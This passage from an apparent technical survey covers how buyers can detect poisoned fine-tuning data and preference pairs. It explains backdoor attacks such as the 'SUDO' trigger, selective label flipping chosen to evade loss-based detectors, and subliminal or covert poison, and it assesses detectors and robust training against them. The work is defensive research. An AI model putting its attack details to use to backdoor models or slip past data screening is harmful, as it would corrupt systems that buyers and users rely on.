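Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried to identify which inputs an attack affects. Their method, FIT, computes the influence of every training example on each input in a set of candidates. An ordinary input has many weak influences and few strong ones, but a targeted input should have a group of unusually strong ones, because a few poisoned examples had to change the model's answer.

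FIT measures how far each training example's influence on an input lies above the median, in units of the typical spread. The input's score is the κ-th highest of these values. With 50,000 training examples, normally distributed influences and κ = 10, an ordinary input would score about 3.5. A score of 8 would strongly suggest that at least ten examples had an unusually large influence on the answer. FIT uses the median and a robust measure of spread so that the poisoned examples don't distort the scale.

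On the film reviews, FIT ranked the target first almost every time. In the hardest image attack, the target's average rank was 1.16, and it slipped only to 1.28 when the attacker designed the poison to have low influence scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd list three situations in which the method may fail:

- there are fewer poisoned examples than κ;
- the poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, and no longer looks unusual;
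- the poisoned examples influence the target no more than clean ones do.

For a language model, the candidates could be the buyer's own test prompts with the trial model's answers. This might work for a topic trigger, since a few thousand varied prompts will probably touch on the topic. It also doesn't require anyone to judge an answer as bad, so it could point to a slant that reads as reasonable. But harmless answers can also depend on a few examples. If only 12 examples mention a particular chemical, they should strongly influence the answer to any question about it. FIT also has no target to find if the trigger is a secret phrase that none of the candidates contains.

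### Screening for a known trait

A buyer can also start from a general trait, such as malice or flattery, instead of a particular response, using the persona vectors that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. The buyer averages a model's representations of responses that show the trait, and separately averages those of responses that do not. The difference between the two averages is a direction $v$ that stands for the trait.

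To screen a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, the buyer lets the model write its own response $y'$ and compares the representations $a$ of the two responses along that direction:

$$\text{projection difference} = v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Subtracting the model's own score matters because some prompts call for the trait. If the training response to a request for a villain's speech scores 3 on malice and the model's own speech would score 2.8, training on it should change the model little. Career advice that scores 1.5 when the model's own answer would score 0 is more suspicious. A faster version, the vector filter, skips the subtraction and uses only $v^{\top}a(x,y)$, so it would rank the villain's speech first.

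Neither method needs a trial run. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), projection differences can catch samples that ordinary content filters based on language models miss. Kowal and colleagues show that both scores roughly approximate Concept Influence, their influence function whose query is the trait direction. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170. At the same rates, a batch of 50,000 would take about 48 minutes, two hours and 16 hours respectively.

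They compared the methods by removing high-scoring examples from four data sets, each half harmless and half bad, and retraining the model. Concept Influence reduced malice the most on every set. The two fast methods beat ordinary influence functions on bad medical advice and malicious opinions, where the text itself is close to malice. Both did much worse on maths problems with wrong solutions, which also made the model somewhat malicious, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely on these problems. This is because the model's representation of a wrong solution contains little malice.

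In a test on real data, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full set raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest gave a score of 0.8 and the same ability to follow instructions. This is a good result for choosing a small training set, but it gives little indication of how many toxic conversations a buyer would catch while keeping 95% of the batch.

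### Investigation and blind screening

These methods are most useful once the buyer has a bad output. The buyer can start with a text search and representation similarity, which need little compute, and use length-corrected gradients if the results are mostly harmless examples on the same subject. The buyer can then test the ranking by retraining without the top-ranked examples. If the behaviour disappears, but remains unchanged after retraining without an equal number of random examples, the buyer has evidence that the top-ranked examples caused it. The buyer should still read the top-ranked examples, since many of them can be clean.

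A buyer who has no bad output to trace can screen for traits named in advance or apply FIT to a broad set of prompts. Some examples will rank highest even in a clean batch, so the buyer needs a threshold from trusted data, as with a language-model judge. Screening for many traits also takes a lot of reading. In a batch of 50,000, reading the top 0.5% for each of 20 traits could mean reading 5,000 examples. A trait direction may also miss a narrow behaviour, such as recommending one bank, unless the buyer has built a direction for it.

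## Screening preference pairs

A preference pair can do harm through its label alone, so the simplest attack is to swap the chosen and rejected responses. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels on 5% of the pairs in a safety dataset without changing any response. They picked pairs in which the rejected response was much longer than the chosen one. The model trained on this data gave a longer answer than a clean model to 73% of test prompts.

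A trigger can limit the reversal to certain prompts. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and marked the more harmful response as chosen. Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor that made answers longer when a question began with "How", a trigger too common for word counts to single out.

An attacker can also keep the labels accurate and choose which pairs go into the batch. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* weakened a model's safety training with ten pairs, each with a harmless prompt and a normal, helpful answer as the preferred response. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added pairs that favoured praise or criticism of a named target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. A language model wrote the planted responses to resemble the originals.

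### How much poison an attack needs

Rando and Tramèr used 42,537 pairs in which people had picked the less harmful response. Poisoning 0.5% of them (212 pairs) cut the accuracy of the reward model, which learns the score $r$, from 75% to 44% on prompts with the trigger. Getting the backdoor into the assistant required poisoning about 5% of the pairs. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label the text. A smaller percentage was enough when training ran for more epochs or the poisoned pairs covered a single harmful topic.

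Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the preference pairs. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, found that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs could be enough to produce harmful answers under DPO, but only if the pairs were carefully selected. They trained a model on clean data, then flipped the pairs whose labels it agreed with most strongly and added a trigger. GPT-4 rated the resulting Llama 2 model's answers 3.42 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.26 after poisoning a random 0.5% and 2.93 after poisoning a random 5%. A dishonest vendor could make this selection because it holds the whole batch before delivery. Attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned pairs. Flipping a selected 25% did about as much harm as flipping a random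 50%.

Newer work also finds that selection matters more than quantity. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped 0.5% of about 102,000 pairs, chosen for their relevance to safety. This lowered the safety score of a 1-billion-parameter reward model from 92.3 to 83.1, while flipping the same number of pairs at random did no damage. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add pairs may need a large number of them. In practice, Baumgärtner and colleagues added pairs equal to 1% or 4.6% of the original data and succeeded with 18 of 24 combinations of target and sentiment. They also poisoned the fine-tuning examples, which helped.

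A buyer won't notice these attacks by training a reward model and checking its accuracy. Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoned reward models matched unpoisoned test labels about 72% of the time, the same as clean reward models.

### The loss of a flipped pair

For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, training minimises

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

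The difference inside the brackets is the margin. If a trusted model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. Flipping the label changes the margin to −2 and raises the loss to 2.13. The DPO loss has the same form, but the score is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ is a constant. This score measures how much more probable the response has become since preference training began.

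Flipping a pair changes its loss by the size of its original margin. The loss rises if the trusted model agreed with the original label and falls if it disagreed. A pair with a margin of 5 goes from a loss of 0.01 to 5.01 and stands out, while one with a margin of 0.2 goes from 0.60 to 0.80 and looks like any other pair with a small margin. Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the pairs whose margins were closest to zero under a clean reward model, then flipped those with the largest difference in length. They did this to protect the model's safety training, but it also hides the flips from any detector that looks for surprising labels.

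Pathmanathan and colleagues favour pairs with the largest margins when choosing which labels to flip, so a trusted model should find those flips much more easily. The trusted model may need to be closely related to the one the attacker used, though, because the pairs that mattered most for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, and the top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma had only 22% in common.

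### Honest disagreement

A trusted reward model often disagrees with honest labels too. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are flipped and the buyer flags every pair whose label the model disagrees with. If the model agrees with 75% of honest labels, the buyer flags 2,475 of the 9,900 honest pairs and, assuming the attacker picked pairs at random, 75 of the 100 flipped ones. Only about 3% of the flagged pairs are flipped. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement.

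| Agreement with honest labels | Honest pairs flagged | Flipped pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,970 | 70 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 2,475 | 75 | 2.9% |
| 84% | 1,584 | 84 | 5.0% |
| 95% | 495 | 95 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

Real agreement rates are near the top of the table. Clean reward models agreed with held-out labels 73% of the time in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, 69.9% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and 71.8% and 72.6% on the two datasets Baumgärtner and colleagues used. The training data for those models came from the same source as the test labels, so a model trained on data from elsewhere would probably agree less often.

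People also disagree. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people recheck 100 random pairs from a public Anthropic helpfulness dataset. They confirmed 69 labels, rejected 13 and called 18 a tie. Excluding ties, agreement was 84%. At that rate, 95% of the flagged pairs would still be honest. A better judge can't remove this limit entirely, because some pairs have no right answer.

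Pairs that an attacker adds can look less suspicious than honest ones. On data from Reddit, the clean reward model of Baumgärtner and colleagues matched the label on about 80% of the planted pairs that set a planted response against an originally rejected one, compared with 72.6% of honest pairs. The planted responses were well written, and the rejected ones were often worse. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider such poison hard to detect. However, thousands of added pairs that mention the same company would show up in a word count, at least if the buyer has comparable data in which the company is rare.

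### Adding up disagreements

Disagreement with the trusted model is weak evidence about a single pair but much stronger evidence about a group of pairs with something in common. Annotator identifiers are useful mainly because they let the buyer group pairs by annotator. Suppose 50 annotators each labelled 200 of the 10,000 pairs, and the trusted model disagrees with a quarter of honest labels. An honest annotator should have about 50 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 6. An annotator who made all 100 flipped labels would have about 100 disagreements, eight standard deviations above the honest average. The buyer could then read that person's 200 pairs, half of them flipped, instead of the 2,550 that the model flagged.

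If ten annotators made ten flips each, they would average 55 disagreements, well within the normal range. An honest annotator may also have a high count after getting the hardest prompts or misreading the instructions. To tell these cases apart, the buyer can ask to have several annotators label some of the same pairs, then compare their answers. The vendor supplies the annotator identifiers, so they help catch a dishonest annotator but not a vendor that spreads its flips over many names.

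In the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked its two responses, which would let a single attacker plant the trigger in the prompt and reverse the ranking. They suggest giving the two tasks to different people. A buyer could require this in the contract and ask for the prompt writer's and ranker's identifiers with every pair.

The same sums can expose a trigger. If "SUDO" occurs in 100 pairs and all of them are flipped, the trusted model should disagree with 75 of the labels instead of the expected 25, which is more than 11 standard deviations higher. If the trigger is "How", and 2,000 pairs contain it but only 100 are flipped, there would be about 550 disagreements instead of 500, which is only 2.6 standard deviations higher. A buyer who tests thousands of words will find harmless ones that score higher than that. These figures assume that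 the flipped pairs were chosen at random. Flipping pairs with small margins would leave a weaker signal.

### Removing the pairs with the highest loss

Wang and colleagues tested a loss filter on their own planted attack. They removed the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss, which matched the share they had flipped, and trained again.

| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
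|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| 5% flipped, then filtered | 76.8 | 65.3% | 12.0% |

The filter undid about two fifths of the added length but made the model more harmful. Wang and colleagues do not report how many flipped pairs it removed. They had flipped pairs with small margins, so many of the highest-loss pairs were probably unflipped ones that were hard for the model, and some of those may have taught it the limits of safe behaviour.

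A buyer who suspects a length attack can use a simpler test. The flipped pairs all have a much longer response marked as preferred, so the buyer can sort the batch by difference in length and check how often the longer response is preferred at each level. A sudden rise among the largest differences would be suspicious, though it could also occur because some labellers are told to favour detailed answers.

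### Influence functions for a suspected bias

Min and colleagues applied influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a chosen loss, to a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They flipped 6.56% of 15,000 pairs about helpfulness to favour longer responses. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour flattery or agreement with the user. The flips imitated a biased annotator rather than an attacker trying to avoid detection.

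The query set contained pairs with the opposite preference. For length, these were 2,629 pairs whose chosen responses were short and helpful. A training pair was suspicious if giving it more weight would raise the loss on the query set. The method reached an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for detectors based on distance or on the reward model's uncertainty. At the same false positive rate, its detection rate was 5.3% higher for length and 14.8% higher for sycophancy than that of GPT-4o, which was prompted to pick the more helpful response.

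An AUROC of 0.80 is still too low for blind screening. If the scores of honest and flipped pairs followed normal distributions of equal width, screening at a 5% false positive rate would catch about a third of the flipped pairs. In a batch of 10,000 pairs with 100 flipped, the buyer would have to read about 530 pairs to find 32 flipped ones.

Results were better on bias that nobody had planted. Min and colleagues ranked the original Anthropic pairs against the set of short responses. People who checked the top 100 judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. So the method can find bad labels in real data when the buyer already suspects a particular bias. Fifty query pairs were enough, but they should resemble the batch. When they came from another dataset, the AUROC for length fell to 0.62.

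The method requires a moderate amount of computation. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which took 11 hours for 100,000 pairs. Each new query then took about a minute and a half, so a buyer can test many suspected biases after preparing the batch once.

They also used influence scores to compare two simulated annotators, an expert and a non-expert, who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Adjusting the non-expert's weights according to the scores raised agreement between the two by 15.8%. If the data identifies real annotators, a buyer might use such scores to see whether an unusual annotator has different priorities, which the vendor can correct with better instructions.

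### Features that separate chosen from rejected responses

Other methods use a sparse autoencoder to find what the model's representations of the chosen responses have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each representation as a few active features out of thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a refusal or an insult.

Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on their reward model. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected responses, and GPT-4o rated how relevant each was to safety. They used the 32 features with the top rating to give every response a safety score. A pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, adjusted for length.

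They used this score both to attack and to clean the data, but never tested the cleaning against the attack. Removing the 4% of original pairs with the lowest scores raised the smaller reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and a larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. These gains are small, given that random flips alone moved the smaller model's score by up to about one point. Flipping a pair reverses the sign of its score, so removing low-scoring pairs should catch flips of pairs that were clearly about safety. It would miss flips that favour longer answers or a brand, unless the buyer also chose features for those.

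Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use similar features to inspect a whole preference set before training. Statistical tests pick out the features that differ most between chosen and rejected responses, and a person decides which ones the model should learn. This method led them to discover that models trained on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, became easier to jailbreak, although nobody had planted the problem.

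This kind of inspection suits a buyer who doesn't know what to look for, but it only works if the pattern is large enough to stand out. Suppose an idea appears in 10% of honest responses, and an attacker plants 100 pairs among 10,000 in which only the chosen response contains it. About 991 pairs then have the idea only in the chosen response and 891 only in the rejected one. That difference is 2.3 standard deviations, which about 170 of 16,000 harmless features would exceed by chance. If the idea appears in only 0.1% of honest responses, the counts are about 110 and 10, a difference of nine standard deviations. A buyer should therefore be able to spot a rare brand name but not a slightly more cheerful tone.

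Bhalla and colleagues tested ways to suppress planted traits, but did not test detection. They changed the data for 5% of the prompts in both fine-tuning and preference training to teach a model traits such as overconfidence, formality or cheerfulness. Since they knew the trait, they could build a direction for it from separate examples. They then subtracted the trait from the reward, steered the model towards it during training so that there was less left to learn, or asked for it in the training prompts so that the model would not treat it as a general habit. All three methods usually reduced the trait substantially. Filtering out the tokens that expressed it was less reliable for broad traits. A buyer who has found an unwanted pattern could use these methods without knowing exactly which pairs are responsible.

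### From a changed behaviour back to the pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a behaviour that resembles a backdoor, although nobody had planted it. After DPO, the public model OLMo 2 complied with dangerous requests if the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction. Goodfire's account of the work, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, reports that harmful answers rose sharply during DPO only when such an instruction was present, and that the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

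The method represents the change in behaviour and each training pair as vectors from inside the model, then ranks the pairs by how closely they match the change. Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels reduced it by 78%. Switching probably works better because the model still learns from the pair, but in the opposite direction. The method also outperformed gradient-based tracing and language-model judges at less than a tenth of the cost. It can group pairs by their effects without a query, which might help a buyer who has no bad output to start from.

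The same approach failed on sycophancy in a newer model. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, and removing up to 60,000 pairs ranked by this method barely lowered it. Reading the pairs would not have helped either, because only 11 of about 260,000 contained a factual correction by the user, and the assistant did not give in to a false correction in any of those 11.

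The cause was which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. In nearly half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a small one wrote the rejected response, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, while reversing all their labels gave 0.6%. Across 15 further training runs with different pairs of source models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. A buyer should ask the vendor which model or person wrote each response, and test the source models directly. This takes less work than tracing pairs and could reveal a trait that does not appear in any pair.

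Fine-tuning examples seem to have the same problem. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* compared probes, a language-model judge and activation-based tracing on broad behaviours and found that they often did worse than removing examples at random.

### Training that tolerates flipped pairs

A buyer can also accept that some flipped labels will remain and limit the damage they can do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) describe one such method, Trim-K, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It removes the $K$ pairs whose labels would do the most damage if flipped, without trying to detect which labels actually were flipped.

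This is possible because of how DPO behaves in a simple type of model, where a response's log-probability depends linearly on a fixed list of its features. Let $v$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let $z$ be the margin. The pair's gradient is $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$. Flipping the pair changes the gradient to $\beta\sigma(z)v$, so the difference is always

$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g = \beta v$$

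The size of this difference, $\beta\|v\|$, does not depend on the model's current weights or on which response is marked as chosen, so the buyer can compute it before training, even from poisoned data. If $\delta$ is the largest value among the pairs left after screening the original $N$, then up to $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. The buyer can also keep the riskiest pairs and give them less weight.

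Yang and colleagues tested both on 160,000 pairs from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each model's preferences between responses drifted from those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the riskiest pairs, the drift was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 with the soft version and 0.018 with Trim-K. Trim-K's advantage was much smaller against an attack aimed at a particular outcome. The drift was 0.118 when Trim-K was combined with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

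The guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of flips, which a buyer has to guess. Guessing high discards more clean data, and when few labels were flipped, that loss could do more harm than the flips. The theory also covers only the linear model. The main tests used fixed sentence features instead of a full language model, and the work on other models is preliminary and limited to small ones. So far this is weak evidence that Trim-K would protect an assistant against a few hundred well-chosen flips.

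Unlike a detector, Trim-K gives the buyer no suspicious pairs to show the vendor and no hint of the trigger. But it does not need to distinguish a malicious flip from an honest disagreement, where detectors have the most trouble. A buyer could use both, investigating annotators or prompts with too many disagreements and then training on the remaining pairs with a robust method.

As a different safeguard, Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest getting fine-tuning examples and preference pairs from separate sources. When they used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned assistant's responses, it seldom picked those that mentioned the target until most of the responses did. They did not retrain the assistant on these choices, so the test only approximates the full process. The protection also depends on having a separate reward model, which DPO lacks because it trains the assistant directly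 on the pairs.

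## Poison that no single example reveals

OLMo 3 learned sycophancy from preference pairs that showed none, because the model that wrote many of the chosen responses was sycophantic. Nobody planted that trait, but a vendor could deliberately spread a tendency across a batch in a similar way. A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

### How small tendencies add up

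The clearest demonstration is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers, and it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Language models could not identify the animal from the sequences.

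Few buyers order number sequences, but the effect also occurs in ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as software and microscopes. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the paraphrases preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

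Gisler and colleagues looked for traces in the text and found nothing useful. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. The word "wave" occurred five times in the dolphin set and once in the neutral set, but each use suited its sentence.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation. They start from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities:

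$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \psi(p,r)\cdot\phi(s)$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $r$ a response and $s$ a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "answer in Spanish"). The functions ψ and φ turn text into vectors with roughly 10,000 entries. Let $v$ be φ(s) minus the vector for no instruction. The dot product of ψ(p,r) and $v$ measures how much more likely the instruction makes the response. Nearly all examples have a small positive or negative value, even those unrelated to the instruction.

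In ordinary data these values mostly cancel out. If 10,000 examples each push the model one unit at random, either towards the behaviour or away from it, the total is typically about 100 units. If each example also consistently pushes 0.1 units towards the behaviour, that adds 1,000. A tendency too small to notice in one example can therefore account for most of the total.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this by choosing examples with a slight positive value from an existing preference dataset. The dataset contained no Spanish, but a model trained on the chosen pairs answered in Spanish. The effects also carried over to other model families.

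Researchers still disagree about the mechanism behind the original number experiments. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) review several explanations in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. The signal may lie in a small set of tokens where the biased model's choice differs from an unbiased one's, or the second model may learn a single direction in its representations. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, a buyer could avoid the problem by training without LoRA, but Hu and colleagues found a stronger effect when they trained only the model's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors.

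According to Anthropic, the number experiments did not work reliably when the two models had different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, probably because they came from the same checkpoint. This limit helps buyers because a vendor would need a model closely related to the buyer's, though one is easy to get if the buyer fine-tunes a public model.

Text can carry a trait between unrelated models if it draws on associations the models share. A commenter on *subliminal learning across models*, a post about such transfer, gives the example of tweed, which is more popular in Britain than elsewhere. Different models can learn the link between tweed and Britain, and a careful reader might notice it too. A link that exists only in one model's weights should be invisible to outsiders, but it should also affect only related models.

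### Known detectors on covert data

Draganov and colleagues tested detectors on text that affects unrelated models. They used four sets of short, ordinary-looking answers that made a model favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. To measure the poison's effect, they asked each trained model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite religion" and counted how often it named the target. On average, the models named it 51% of the time after training on the poisoned sets and 0.25% of the time after training on clean ones.

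The word count and the theme reader had each caught every example containing the inserted string "BadMagick". The table shows how much of the covert data they caught. The informed word count compared the poisoned set with a clean version of the same data, and the informed judge was given the target and a description of how the attack worked.

| Detector | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
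|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Informed word count | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Theme reader | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Informed judge | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The word count's detection rate was little better than its false positive rate, which was 3.6% on a clean set. The theme reader did worse than chance, because its false positive rate on the same set, 7.8%, was higher than its detection rate.

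The informed judge did find real traces. In the United Kingdom set, one answer to a request for two examples of a liquid was "Tea. Rain." Another answer gave the equation of a straight line as y = mx + c, the usual form in British schools. But removing such answers helped little. Across four models and four targets, the attack's average success rate was 48% after this filter, compared with 56% after removing a random 10% of the data. Paraphrasing every answer with another model worked best, but the success rate was still 36%.

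A similar judge did much better when told exactly what to look for. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two earlier attacks that hide information in harmless variations of an answer, and gave the judge the code used to hide it. The judge caught all 1,035 encoded examples of each attack and flagged no ordinary ones. The covert sets have no such code, and a judge can't identify the answers that carry the effect from the target alone.

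The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the data that remained after each of the other detectors had filtered it. These detectors include isolation forest, which is a general method for finding outliers, and a classifier trained on known poison for the same four targets.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
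| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Trained classifier | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from one training run and 50 questions, so two rates near 60% can differ by almost 20 points by chance. None of the four representation-based methods was clearly better than random removal. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack, whose examples it recognised best, and weakened two others, but it needs labelled examples of the poison, which no real buyer would have.

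These results are weaker evidence against the four representation methods than the table suggests. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE look for a poisoned minority that differs from a clean majority, but every example in these sets was poisoned, so removing any part of a set leaves the poison share at 100%. The representations also came from a general sentence encoder that had never trained on the data, so it could not have learned to respond to the poison, as a model trained on the data might. A fairer test would hide covert examples in a mostly clean batch and use representations from a trial run. Detection would probably still be hard, since the examples share neither a trigger nor a planted output.

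A buyer can also weaken this kind of poison by diluting it. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered, not the count. This is probably because clean answers to open-ended questions train the model away from the slant, whereas clean data without a trigger does little to weaken a triggered backdoor. Buying equal amounts of data from five vendors limits one wholly poisoned batch to 20% of the total, but this protects the buyer only if the other batches are clean.

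Covert poison can be hard to filter even when it has a trigger. Draganov and colleagues used a set of 50,000 examples, half of them poisoned, to plant a preference for Catholicism that grew stronger when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The preference survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

The attack's strength is hard to predict. In tests with 30 public figures, training on 10,000 poisoned examples made the largest model name Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often but had no effect for Pablo Picasso. All the sets contained only very short answers, so the results may not hold for longer ones. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern.

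### Ten examples of one task

Some patterns are invisible in one example but obvious in a small group. In the PoisonForge benchmark, Sun and colleagues mixed 10 poisoned examples from one task, such as writing a poem from a title, with 50 examples from each of 20 other tasks. The poisoned examples train a model to mention a chosen name, place, animal or year. Their prompts contain no trigger, because the task itself sets off the behaviour.

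Some settings call for one mention per response and others for five, either of one fixed item or of any member of a category. For poems of about 500 words, the 12 models included the content in 38.8% of their outputs on average. Eleven of the 12 exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable setting, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Two story-writing tasks gave lower averages of 22.0% and 12.3%.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the behaviour. The content appeared in only 0.47% of outputs on other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. Searching the batch for a suspicious output could fail too. When models learned from the poison to mention any year, the ten training poems contained seven different years, but the models used an average of 39 different years. A buyer who noticed a model putting "2008" in its poems might find no training poem with that year.

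The success rate depended heavily on the training method. In tests on three models, it averaged 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the signal over more weights, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for it, which could explain part of the gap. Training the models to predict the prompt as well as the response lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

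Sun and colleagues tested no filters. They describe the poisoned examples as indistinguishable from benign ones, which may be true of a single poem but is less convincing for all ten together. A buyer who sorted the batch by task would see ten poems that all mention Guatemala, or that all mention a bird. In the settings with one fixed item, the item appears in capitals in the poisoned responses, so a word count should find it.

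The poison would be harder to spot among hundreds of clean poems, but those poems would also teach the model to write without the planted content. The benchmark doesn't cover that case, because in it only the poisoned examples teach the target task. Its results therefore apply best to a batch in which one person wrote a small, specialised part.

### What a whole batch can show

A filter that judges examples one at a time can use only the content of each example. An honest writer could also have answered "Tea. Rain.", so a filter that removes this answer from a poisoned batch will also remove it from an honest one. The batches differ in how often such answers occur, which no single example can show. The theme reader uses many examples to choose its themes, but it still accepts or rejects each example separately.

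A simple model shows how much information a single example lacks. Suppose a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned examples score 0.1 higher than clean ones on average. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of clean examples flags 6.1% of poisoned ones, which is about what the word count achieved. The average over a batch is much more precise. In a batch of $n$ examples with poison share ε and a shift of δ per poisoned example, the average lies above its clean value by

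$$z = \varepsilon\,\delta\sqrt{n}$$

standard errors. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.1, that is 22 standard errors if the whole batch is poisoned, 2.2 if a tenth is, and 0.2 if a hundredth is. Comparing batches could therefore reveal a weak tendency that runs through a whole delivery, but not the same tendency in 1% of it.

In practice the buyer doesn't know which score to average. Honest batches also differ far more than chance would explain, because vendors use different writers, models and instructions. The comparison would be fairer if two vendors answered the same prompts under the same instructions, which would remove differences in subject but not style.

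Some published results show that poisoned sets can differ measurably from clean ones when each set is compared as a whole. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to assign each example to the clean set or to one of four poisoned sets, each with a different target. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is too inaccurate for filtering individual examples, but over thousands of examples it would separate some of the sets with near certainty. The comparison was also unusually close, because the clean and poisoned sets came from the same model and the same kinds of prompt. However, the classifier learned from labelled poison, and a similar one might separate data from two honest vendors just as well.

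Word counts are a less promising way to compare batches. Gisler and colleagues compared 10,000 paraphrases with a matching neutral set and found no useful cue, even though only one of the sets changed the model's preferences.

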